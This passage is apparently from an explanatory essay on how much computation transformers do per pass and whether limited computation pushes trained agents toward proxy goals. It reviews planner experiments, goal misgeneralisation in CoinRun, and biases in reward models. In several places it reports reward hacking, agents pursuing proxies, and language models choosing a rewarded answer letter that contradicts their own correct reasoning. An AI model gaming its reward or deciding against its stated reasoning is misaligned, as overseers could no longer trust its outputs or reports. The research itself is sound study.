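| Tower of London (moving balls between pegs to match a target) | 37 | 70 | 17 seconds |
| KenKen (a number puzzle like sudoku) | 3 | 15 | 15 seconds |
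| Following a chain of up to ten lookups | 63 | 100 | Too long to estimate |

Astra improved on all of these, but its horizon is much shorter on the tasks that most resemble planning or search. On Tower of London, a standard psychological test of planning, its horizon is only seconds. The perfect score on chains of lookups is less impressive if the prompt contains all the links, because the doubling method could then follow ten of them in four rounds.

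At the other extreme, Astra's longest measurable horizon on a short-answer task was 2.6 hours, for spotting sabotage in a record of another agent's actions. A person may spend most of that time reading the record, whereas a transformer reads all of it in parallel. An average over such different tasks is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead a model can plan.

There seem to be no comparable figures yet for the GPT-6.2 version of Astra or for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

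### Questions with one more step

In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote new questions that no model could have seen in training. Each requires looking up a chain of facts, with each answer needed to find the next. In one, the model has to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain city's airport is named after the inventor. Subramani asked the question 20 or 50 times in each of four versions, which identify the city less and less directly.

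| How the question identifies the city | Astra, per cent right | GPT-5.6 Sol, per cent right |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The last national capital downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" replaces "the Danube" | 62 | 4 |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" replaces "Ulm" | 20 | 0 |

Astra has surely learned where Einstein was born, so the fall from 62 to 20 per cent suggests that the limit is the number of steps it can do rather than missing facts. Subramani puts that limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. People who know the facts could answer these questions in under two minutes, whereas Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics is around half an hour.

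This was an informal study of 24 prompts, and each percentage comes from repeated attempts at a single question. A model may also skip steps, for example by directly associating Einstein with the Danube. But because Subramani made up the questions, the results count against the theory that Astra's improvement comes entirely from memorised test problems.

### Filler tokens and repeated problems

Text that contains no reasoning can also help a model. In the same study of mathematics problems, Greenblatt made models answer immediately, but first gave them either filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, or extra copies of the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 per cent of the 907 competition problems right without either addition, and 51 per cent with either the filler or the problem stated five times. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well as the numbers.

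The effect was larger on computer-generated arithmetic, where each problem combines six to eight whole numbers. It also varied a lot between models:

| Model | Problem stated once, per cent right | Problem stated ten times | Counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

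Earlier work had found that models released before 2024 couldn't benefit from filler text such as counting. The first model to benefit measurably in Greenblatt's tests was Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024. Astra gains more than Opus 4.5 did. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77 per cent to about 89 per cent, but hardly improved its performance on some other tasks. Counting to 10 lowered its score on a test of strategic reasoning by 14 points.

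Filler helps because a transformer runs every token of the prompt through all its layers before it answers. At each filler token, attention can bring in numbers from the problem for the layers to work on, and the final position can collect the results. For example, in (12 × 7) + (9 × 8), the network could compute the two products at different filler positions in the same layers, then add them in a later layer.

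The extra positions don't make the network deeper. Information can move from one position to a later one only while it also moves up through the layers, so no chain of operations can pass through more layers than the model has, however many filler tokens there are. In ((12 × 7) − 9) × 8, each operation needs the result of the one before, so dividing the work between positions wouldn't shorten the chain.

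Repeating the problem gives the network the same extra positions as filler, and probably also helps because every word in the second copy can draw on the whole problem. In the first copy, the model may process a number before it reaches the question. This difference may explain why weaker models benefit more from repeats than from filler.

Adding three hundred positions to a one-sentence problem multiplies the computation several times over, but Greenblatt estimates that repeats or filler lengthen a model's time horizon by only about 1.3 times. The gain would probably be larger if total operations were the main limit on immediate answers. Serial depth may be the limit instead, or the models may never have learned to use empty positions well, since ordinary training does little to reward this. Greenblatt also can't rule out that the extra positions help only with arithmetic, which most of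 the problems involve.

### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers add serial steps, which filler can't do. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion weights on about 800 billion tokens. It has only eight layers, in three groups, and produces a token as follows:

1. Two opening layers convert the text into an internal representation.
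2. The model creates a second list of numbers for each position, called the state, and fills it with random values.
3. Four middle layers take in both the representation and the state, and produce a new state.
4. The model repeats step 3 as many times as the user chooses, each time with the latest state and the original representation.
5. Two closing layers convert the final state into probabilities for the next token.

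With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers in sequence, although the model stores weights for only eight.

The middle layers are meant to improve an answer gradually, which they can't do reliably without access to the question, so they receive the original representation on every loop. The starting state is random to encourage the network to settle on the same result wherever it begins. During training, Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random, usually using a moderate number but occasionally a very large one, so that the model would learn to work with different amounts of computation. To save memory, they adjusted the weights using only the last few loops of each run.

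They hoped that a design with few weights and a lot of computation would favour general strategies over memorisation. If too little computation per step pushes training towards heuristics, more computation with no extra room for stored rules should push it towards procedures such as search.

*Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 paper that Raschka describes, provides some evidence for this. It measured memory and reasoning separately, and found that running layers repeatedly hardly changed how much information a model could store but improved performance on mathematics problems with several steps. This improvement doesn't show that the looped models searched, because they may have applied better heuristics or the same ones more times.

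### How many loops help

The number of useful loops depends on the task. Raschka notes that in the model Geiping and colleagues trained, performance levelled off after about eight loops on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a short text. School mathematics problems and programming tasks benefited from more loops. The model can also stop automatically when its predictions for the next token barely change from one loop to the next.

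Most other looped models use very few loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B's developers found that a third run through the layers improved the model slightly, but not enough to justify the extra computation, and made training less stable. ByteDance's Ouro, which has 2.6 billion weights, runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layer runs in sequence.

Loops reduce the number of weights a model needs but not its computation, since running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once. *SMELT* (September 2026), another paper that Raschka summarises, tested whether loops help when the amount of computation stays the same. It ran the middle half of a model's layers twice, made the model narrower to compensate, and kept the total number of weights about the same. It estimates that the looped design needs 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to reach the same accuracy in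 predicting text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, an article in *Fortune*, mentions studies with savings of 50 to 90 per cent. *SMELT*'s estimate is probably a better guide to what loops contribute by themselves, because its comparison holds so much else equal.

Another design, the full-bandwidth transformer, feeds the final internal state from one token into the pass for the next, along with the token itself. The chain of unwritten computation can then grow with the length of the text. In an August 2026 experiment on a model with a billion weights, this shortened the chain of thought on mathematics problems without reducing accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after further training to follow instructions.

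### What is known about Astra's design

Shortly before Astra's release, *The Information* reported, citing inside sources, that the model uses recurrent depth, also called looping. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited its use of looping. If Kahn's account is accurate, the researchers came close to confirming that Astra has some loops, but OpenAI has not published a description of them.

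Pachocki has said only that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A model could meet this limit by running all of GPT-4's layers twice, by running half of them twice, or by having up to twice as many ordinary layers and no loops.

A factor of two seems small beside an increase in the mathematics horizon from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes. Subramani suggests that loops may be especially useful for looking up facts in sequence. An ordinary transformer stores facts in particular layers. If the network identifies a river as the Danube in layer 20, but the facts about the capitals on the Danube are stored in layer 10, it can't retrieve them in the same pass. Running the same layers again makes those facts available. A modest increase in depth could therefore allow several more lookups, though Subramani presents this only as a hypothesis.

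Raschka thinks that loops may have helped Astra a little, but that it succeeded mainly because of better training methods and data. This is plausible because small transformers trained on star graphs learned to look far fewer steps ahead than their layers allowed. If training usually leaves that much depth unused, better training could greatly extend what a model works out before it writes anything, even without extra layers.

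## Planning agents that do better with a goal other than the designer's

A model that works out more in a single pass could use the extra computation for any goal, so its time horizon has no bearing on whether limited computation favours proxy goals. According to the precomputation argument, a planner with little computation can earn more of the designer's reward by pursuing a goal other than the designer's. Researchers can test this without training a network by building a small planner with a known limit on computation, giving it different goals, and measuring how well it does by the designer's standard.

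### The optimal reward problem

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran experiments in which planning agents did better with a goal other than the designer's. They separate two rewards that are usually the same. The designer's reward measures how well the agent does, and the internal reward is what the agent tries to maximise when it plans. The designer's reward is analogous to a training objective and the internal reward to a learned objective, except that the designer writes the internal reward into the agent.

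The optimal reward problem is to find the internal reward that makes a given agent do best by the designer's standard. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, states it in one line:

R* = argmax over R of E[ U(h) ], where h is the history that agent G(R) produces in environment M

- G(R) is the agent, a fixed planner with R as its internal reward.
- h is everything the agent observes and does.
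- U(h) is the total or average of the designer's reward over that history.
- E is the average over chance events.

The internal reward R doesn't appear in U, so it affects U only through the agent's behaviour. If the candidates include the designer's own reward, the best candidate does at least as well as that reward. Sorg and colleagues argue that whether it does better depends on the agent's limits.

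Sorg and colleagues conjectured that, in many environments, a limited agent with a well-chosen internal reward does better than any equally limited agent with the designer's reward. They also conjectured that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a different reward. Sorg later treated this second claim as a consequence of the definitions. "Unlimited" means that the designer can choose any way of turning histories into actions, including the one that does best by the designer's reward, so a different reward can't improve on it. Finding the best agent within a limit is usually intractable, so in their experiments Sorg and colleagues changed only the reward of an ordinary planner.

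### Worms at the ends of corridors

The first experiment uses a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor, open at the left and closed at the right, with walls between the rows. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise. The agent can see the whole grid, including the worm, and learns the effects of its actions by counting what has followed each one.

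To choose an action, the agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead, called its planning depth:

value of an action at depth d = expected [ reward + 0.99 × value of the best next action at depth d − 1 ]

At depth 0 every value is zero, and the agent breaks ties at random. The longest trip between worms takes six moves and a bite, and the reward arrives one step later, so a depth of 8 is always enough to see the next reward. An agent with a depth of 4 can't see any reward from the end of the wrong corridor. All its actions look equally good, so it wanders at random until it comes close enough to the worm.

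Sorg and colleagues gave the agent an internal reward with two parts:

internal reward = a × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second part of the reward is zero for repeating an action from one step ago and 0.9b for repeating one from ten steps ago. The designer doesn't care about variety, but this reward leads the agent away from places it has just been, so it explores the grid systematically.

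For each depth from 0 to 9, the researchers tried many values of a and b, running the agent for 10,000 steps with each pair. They then compared the best pair with the designer's reward, averaging over 200 trials of 200,000 steps each. At depth 0, the agent moved at random whatever its reward. At depths 8 and 9, the designer's reward was already optimal. At the depths in between, the altered reward helped a great deal. In some cases, an agent with the altered reward did at least as well as one that had the designer's reward and looked two steps further ahead.

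This is direct evidence that a planner with limited computation can do better with a goal that isn't the designer's. The limit is also relevant to neural networks, because planning depth restricts how many steps the agent can work through in sequence, much as the number of layers does in a forward pass. The designer's trial runs are a form of precomputation, since the designer does them once and the agent benefits at every step.

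The altered reward helps because some of it is always within a few steps, while the worm may be farther away than the planner can search. It doesn't take less computation to score, as a proxy does in the precomputation argument, since checking whether the agent has eaten is at least as easy as checking when it last took an action. The gain also vanishes at depth 0, where computation is scarcest, because an agent that doesn't plan can't use any goal. This case is missing from the earlier calculation of how good a proxy has to be, which assumed that the planner could always score some plans.

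### Limits on sight, memory and time

A second experiment used the same grid, but the agent could see the worm only when it was on the same square. It could plan to unlimited depth. With the designer's reward it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two in 200,000 steps, because it kept returning to the same place to look. An agent moving at random would have found about 1,200 in that time. With the best internal reward, the agent ate 0.0745 worms per step, compared with 0.1153 for an unlimited agent that kept track of where it had looked. This gain is much larger than any in the first experiment, but it is weak evidence about computation because the agent was limited by what it could see and remember rather than by how far it could plan.

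In two more experiments, the agent's model of the world was wrong in one place. One grid had a dark room covering two squares that the agent couldn't tell apart. With the designer's reward, the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best internal reward penalised places where the agent's predictions had been failing, so the agent took the longer route around the room. Its score rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 possible without using the room.

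The other grid had a fan that blew the agent backwards. There, the agent earned 0.0782 with the reward tuned for the dark room, almost as much as with a reward tuned for the fan (0.0806) and far more than with the designer's reward (0.0335). A penalty for bad predictions, unlike "reach something red", compensates for a weakness in the agent itself, which remains when the environment changes.

The best internal reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In an experiment in Sorg's thesis, the designer's reward is 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish, but the agent needs a worm as bait to catch a fish. The agent takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish by trial and error. If its lifetime is between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, learning to fish isn't worthwhile because too little time is left to use the skill, and the best internal reward strongly favours worms and heavily penalises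 fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favours fish and penalises worms, which stops the agent from eating its bait. When the internal reward had to keep the designer's order of preference, agents switched to fishing only when lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

This experiment limits learning time, and it also shows that the reward that is best for a short lifetime becomes a handicap in a longer one. An agent with the reward tuned for 25,000 steps quickly learns to eat worms and keeps doing so. By step 26,000, an agent with the reward tuned for fishing has overtaken it.

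### A different goal or a better estimate

Chess programs have long dealt with limited planning depth in another way, by searching a few moves ahead and then scoring the last position in each line with an estimate of how the game will go from there. The goal is still to win, and the score stands in for the part of the game that the program can't search. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) examines whether changing the goal can do anything that such an estimate can't.

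If planning depth is the only limit, changing the agent's goal can't do better than giving it accurate value estimates. With a perfect estimate of future reward from every state, a planner that looks one step ahead chooses as well as one that looks all the way. A short-sighted agent in the corridor world could therefore have kept the designer's goal and matched a full planner, given an accurate value for every situation. The altered reward needed far less information, since it had only two numbers to tune. In a world too large for accurate estimates, adding a simple extra reward might be more practical, but the corridor experiment didn't test this.

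A planner's behaviour may not even reveal which of the two it uses. Let L(s) be the estimated future reward from state s, and let γ be the discount on later rewards (0.99 in the corridors). Suppose a designer removes the estimate from the planner and instead changes the reward for each step from s to the next state s′ to

designer's reward + γL(s′) − L(s)

When the planner adds up a path of H steps, each intermediate L appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. The total is

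designer's total + γ^H × L(last state) − L(first state)

Every path starts from the same state, so the final term doesn't affect which path the agent chooses. The remaining terms are exactly the designer's goal with an estimate added at the end of the path. Sorg and colleagues note that, for the planning methods they studied, the two agents behave identically, though only one has the designer's reward.

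An internal reward can also depend on the route, so it can favour one of two paths that start and finish in the same places. An estimate made at the end can't do this, because it is the same for both paths. Rewarding the route helps when the planner makes mistakes along the way as well as stopping too early.

The researchers tested this in mazes of 25 squares, eight of which were pits that sent the agent back to the start. In one version, moves didn't go as intended a fifth of the time, and the planner considered only two randomly sampled outcomes for each action, so an unlucky sample that ended in a pit could make a good move look terrible. In the other version, moves always went as intended, but the planner judged each action by averaging over 100 trial paths, including early ones with poor moves. In both versions, unrestricted rewards led to nearly optimal behaviour at every planning depth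 tested, and outperformed estimates applied at the end of the search. Those estimates became less useful as the search got deeper, because errors built up in parts of the search that the estimates couldn't correct.

So an agent does not need a different goal from the designer's just because its search is short. It has a stronger reason to need one if its search is unreliable throughout. This is probably common, because any practical planner in a large world has to sample or skip most of the possibilities.

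### Why creatures want food

Economists have studied the same problem in living things, asking why evolution gave people a desire for food and not only for descendants. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare evolution to the owner of a firm and the creature to its manager. The creature knows local conditions, such as where food is plentiful this year, but it can't discover the long-run effects of a balanced diet, which show up only over many generations. A built-in taste for certain foods gives it the benefit of that history and leaves it free to decide where to look for them.

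Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) made this precise with a creature that repeatedly chooses between two options whose payoffs it doesn't know. Robson assumes that the creature gets many tries and that each level of consumption leads to a particular expected rate of offspring. If the creature values consumption according to that rate, a simple rule of thumb leads it to the best option without any beliefs about probabilities. A creature following any rule that works for all possible payoffs must act as if it had the same values.

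The creature could instead count its offspring, but it has too few of them to learn from. Robson and Robalino give an example in which option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. A creature tries each once, commits to whichever gave more, and tosses a coin if they tie. It picks A with probability

(2/3 × 2/3) + 1/2 × (2 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 2/3

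and so makes the wrong choice a third of the time. A creature born with a preference for A never does.

This is a shortage of data, not of computation. Robson concedes in a survey of the field, *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), that assuming many repetitions plays down complexity. To show how complexity might matter, he compares desires to the scores that the chess computer Deep Blue gave to pieces and positions because it could look only a few moves ahead. But Deep Blue used those scores as estimates at the end of a search, and its goal was still to win. Vromen objects more broadly, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003), that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other work on evolution.

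Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, come closer to a limit on thinking. In their model, a creature can accept or reject an option, such as a meal that involves some danger. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects, but it has only rough impressions of both. Success is worth 1 to it, and the act of eating is worth an extra y. It therefore eats if

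y + (its estimate of p − its estimate of q) > 0

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of y that leads to the most successes is zero only if the two options are equally good on average whenever they look equally good to the creature. Otherwise, a built-in taste or distaste for eating improves its choices.

For example, suppose p can be anything from 0 to 1 and the creature perceives it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the creature's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1. When p equals that impression, p is 1/2 on average, so eating is better by 1/6 on average. The best y is 1/3, which makes the creature eat unless eating looks worse by more than 1/3. The size of y depends on the creature's mistakes in close decisions, not on how valuable eating is overall, so y would be zero for a creature that judged every meal perfectly.

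Sorg calls the idea that rewards can make up for limited computation the "computational analog" of this one. In both cases, an agent that reasons perfectly has no use for extra desires. But the economic result depends on the assumption that the creature must interpret all its impressions by the same rule. If evolution could give it a suitable rule for each kind of impression, y would again be zero. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the assumption by pointing out that a mutation can easily make carrots taste a little better, while building in knowledge of vitamin A would be far harder.

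They use similar reasoning to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose a trip into a snake-infested swamp is fatal one time in 1,000 and otherwise uneventful, while eating a poisonous mushroom is fatal two times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater sick. The mushroom is more dangerous, but people who eat it usually survive and learn from the sickness that it is poisonous. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning before the fatal bite, so a fear that persists despite reassurance is more useful for snakes than for mushrooms.

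### Goals written in and goals learned

These results support one part of the argument that trained networks can learn proxy goals. If two planners differ only in their goals, the one with the wrong goal can score higher on the designer's measure, so a process that selects only on score would choose it. In the maze with red doors, by contrast, the two goals led to equal scores.

In these experiments, each agent had a planner and a separate reward, and the designer changed only the reward. Training by gradient descent can instead adjust the whole network at once. It might lengthen the network's look-ahead, improve its value estimates, or add a heuristic such as "leave a corridor you have just searched". A network with that heuristic would behave much like the agent rewarded for variety, but the heuristic wouldn't make variety a goal, and the network might have no separate goal.

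In the mazes with pits, Sorg and colleagues found the altered rewards by gradient ascent, starting from the designer's reward and adjusting it a little at a time while the agent acted. So gradual training can move a planner's goal away from the designer's if the planner has a distinct goal. The experiments didn't test whether training produces such planners, and researchers have to study trained agents to find out.

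The economic models apply less well to neural networks. They assume that it is much easier to change what a creature likes than what it knows. But training gives language models a great deal of knowledge, including facts about vitamin A. A network that can learn how its actions affect the training objective has less need for a built-in taste to make up for its ignorance, though it may still lack the computation to apply what it knows in a single pass.

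Fixed weights also make it harder to tell a goal from an estimate. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues apply the optimal reward problem to evolution, with reproductive success in place of the designer's reward. They distinguish rewards built in by evolution from the value an animal learns to place on things that predict reward. Learned values fade when those things stop predicting reward. Because the urge to explore doesn't fade in this way and appears in children soon after birth, they consider it built in. A network whose weights no longer change may have no way to correct a bad estimate, except within the text or memory it is working with. In a new environment, it could keep pursuing a worthless intermediate outcome as persistently as if it were the goal.

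A more capable planner can also do worse with a reward that suited a limited one. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the final goal gives a large reward, M, but then leaves the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. The proxy also gives a small reward for a stepping stone on the way. By staying on the stepping stone, an agent can average M/20 per step, more than it would get by going on to the final goal and starting again. A planner that could work out the long-run average would therefore stay there, while one that looked only a step or two ahead would be more likely to go for the large reward, as the designer intended.

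Sorg and colleagues chose a new reward for every planning depth, so they didn't measure this effect in the corridors. To measure it, they could have tuned a reward for an agent that looks three steps ahead, kept that reward fixed, and then let the agent look eight steps ahead.

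## Evidence on goals learned by trained networks

To show that limited computation caused a proxy goal, an experiment would have to separate two outcomes that always went together in training and also vary how much computation the network can use. Most experiments so far have done only one of these.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent stays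 competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, an agent with standard training got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the changed levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have got the coin slightly more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

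Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three other environments:

| Reward in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese, always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the corner |
| A yellow diagonal line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89 per cent of the time) |
| Opening chests with keys, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

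In CoinRun, the agent went for the coin far more reliably when just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the trained agent could find coins anywhere.

### Explanations that don't need computation

As in the maze with red doors, the true goal and the proxy earned identical rewards in the original CoinRun training. The network could therefore keep whichever goal it learned first, and "move right" is easy to learn because it doesn't require recognising any object. The simplicity bias of ordinary training could explain this result even if the network had enough computation to pursue the true goal.

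"Move right" also takes less computation than looking for a coin, so a slight preference for goals that need less computation could also explain why the network learned it when both goals fit the training equally well. But agents trained with a few randomly placed coins did learn to pursue the coin, so the network had enough computation to do so. Langosco and colleagues mention limited computation as one reason agents might do better with proxies, citing the earlier work on planners with altered rewards, but they didn't vary the amount of computation.

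One of their maze experiments is closer to the case described by the precomputation argument, in which a proxy survives although it sometimes loses reward. They placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, so the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was. The agent kept using location until the region was quite large. This could be a sign of pressure toward a goal that takes less computation, but when the region is small, the corner is still nearly right and training has little error to correct.

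It is also unclear whether these agents have goals in the strict sense. Their training method uses an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. A planner that chose moves using the critic's estimates would have stopped. The actor may simply have learned the heuristic "keep moving right", and Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't show that the network optimises anything internally.

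### What decides between two goals

Later work has tried to predict which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object, and 96 trained on two objects in succession. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them new to the agent, and recorded which object it reached first.

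The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. For about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas colour had mattered more with the yellow gem.

Goals from early training also tended to persist. If an agent first learns to reach red diamonds and then red crosses, its attraction to red gets stronger in the second stage. Because red already leads it to the reward, it learns less about crosses than it otherwise would. Reversing the stages can therefore produce different preferences, even with the same network and the same two objects.

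Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history alone, using a simple model of how reward strengthens the value of each feature. The model has no term for computation, and they didn't need one to explain the differences they saw. However, they didn't vary the agents' computation, so they can't rule out that it matters.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varied the training method and the share of training levels in which the true goal and a proxy goal require different behavior. Both affected which goal the agents learned. Agents that failed at the true goal were still good at reaching the proxy.

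*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training language models on multiple-choice questions with a reward that was always correct but correlated with the position of the answer. The trained models could write reasoning that supported the right answer and then choose the letter that training had rewarded. A shortage of computation is an especially poor explanation for this behavior, because the models had already worked out the right answer before choosing the letter.

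### Larger networks and faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty rewards across four simulated environments, using networks of different widths and depths. Depending on the environment, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest. Larger networks often earned more of the reward used in training but did worse by the measure the designers cared about.

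In one environment, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped cars made no progress.

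The designers' measure fell as networks got larger in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain size. Size helped in some other cases. In the video game Riverraid, one reward was for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they also scored more points in the ordinary game.

These results seem to contradict the precomputation argument, which predicts fewer proxy goals when a network has more computation. But Pan and colleagues use "proxy" for the faulty reward itself, which is the training objective:

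| Case | What the designers want | What training rewards | What the agent pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin | The coin | The end of the level |
| Motorway, larger networks | Short journeys | High average speed | High average speed |

The precomputation argument is about the difference between the reward and what the agent pursues. In the motorway task, larger networks followed the reward more closely, as the argument implies they would, and this did harm because the reward was wrong.

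The experiment isn't much evidence for the argument either. The smaller networks may have pursued speed less skilfully, without having short journeys as a goal. Finer control over the cars also lowered the score on the designers' measure, as did longer training in Riverraid under another faulty reward. Neither changes the computation per step, so more skill from any source may be enough to exploit a faulty reward.

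### Reward models that score in one pass

A closer test comes from reward models, which score the answers of language models. Developers use the scores as the reward in further training. Most reward models are language models with the text output replaced by a single number, so they judge an answer in one forward pass. They are trained to match human preferences. Length, tidy formatting and agreement with the user correlate with those preferences and are probably easier to detect than a mistake in an argument. Other models, usually called judges, can write out reasoning before giving a score or verdict. If limited computation per pass leads models to rely on easy cues, reasoning first should reduce that reliance.

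*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models that each score an answer in a single pass. To measure the effect of length, it compared their scores for wrong answers to school mathematics problems with their scores for right answers of about 170 words and for padded versions of those right answers, about 480 words long. The oldest model couldn't tell right from wrong at normal length, but it strongly preferred the padded right answers to the wrong ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias, sometimes preferring a shorter wrong answer to a padded right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and overcorrected. Since all these models use a single pass, a limit on computation can't explain why the bias changed direction.

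Fein and colleagues also reduced the length bias by removing one direction from the model's final activations. This adds no reasoning steps, and average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

Agreement with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues chose questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, although they could identify the right answer in one pass without the suggestion. Greater capacity may reduce this effect. Of two models from the same family with similar training, the one with 0.6 billion weights favoured the user's answer 43 per cent of the time, and the one with 8 billion did so 24 per cent of the time. But another developer's model, also with 8 billion weights, did so 58 per cent of the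 time.

Some reliance on these cues is reasonable, because longer answers are often more informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that correcting for length can make a reward model less accurate overall. It also argues that the cues are linked, so a model that relies less on length may rely more on agreement or confident wording.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The RM-Bench benchmark separates style from correctness. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The right answer has the richer style in the easy pairs, and the wrong answer does in the hard pairs. A model that relies on style therefore does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

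*Think Twice* (2025) reports an overall RM-Bench score of 83.9 for a large reasoning model, compared with about 71 for one-pass models that score highly on an ordinary benchmark. But small reasoning models performed worse on average than even weak one-pass models. The models also differ in size and training. In addition, a model's overall score can rise because the model gets better at spotting mistakes, even if style affects it just as much.

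Comparing a model with itself avoids some of these problems. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning. They added a misleading cue to pairs of answers and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. These are the results for the model with 4 billion weights:

| Cue | Verdict unchanged without reasoning, per cent | With reasoning, per cent |
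|---|---|---|
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |
| Order of the answers swapped | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claim that 90 per cent of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Name of a well-known model or "human expert" attached | 91.2 | 93.2 |

Reasoning also made the judge about 10 percentage points more accurate and took less than twice the computation. Adding seven solved examples to the prompt took about eight times the computation and gained only 4.5 points. Extra steps in sequence therefore seem to help more than extra computation spread over a longer prompt. However, a more accurate judge has fewer close decisions, so a cue might change fewer of its verdicts even if the judge gave the cue the same weight.

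Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. On one set of human preferences, a false claim that most people favoured the worse answer lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 73 to 37 per cent. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family, fell from 70 to 25 per cent. R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four preference sets, but it was still easily swayed. Reasoning also introduced a new weakness. Putting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers made reasoning models more likely to choose the later one.

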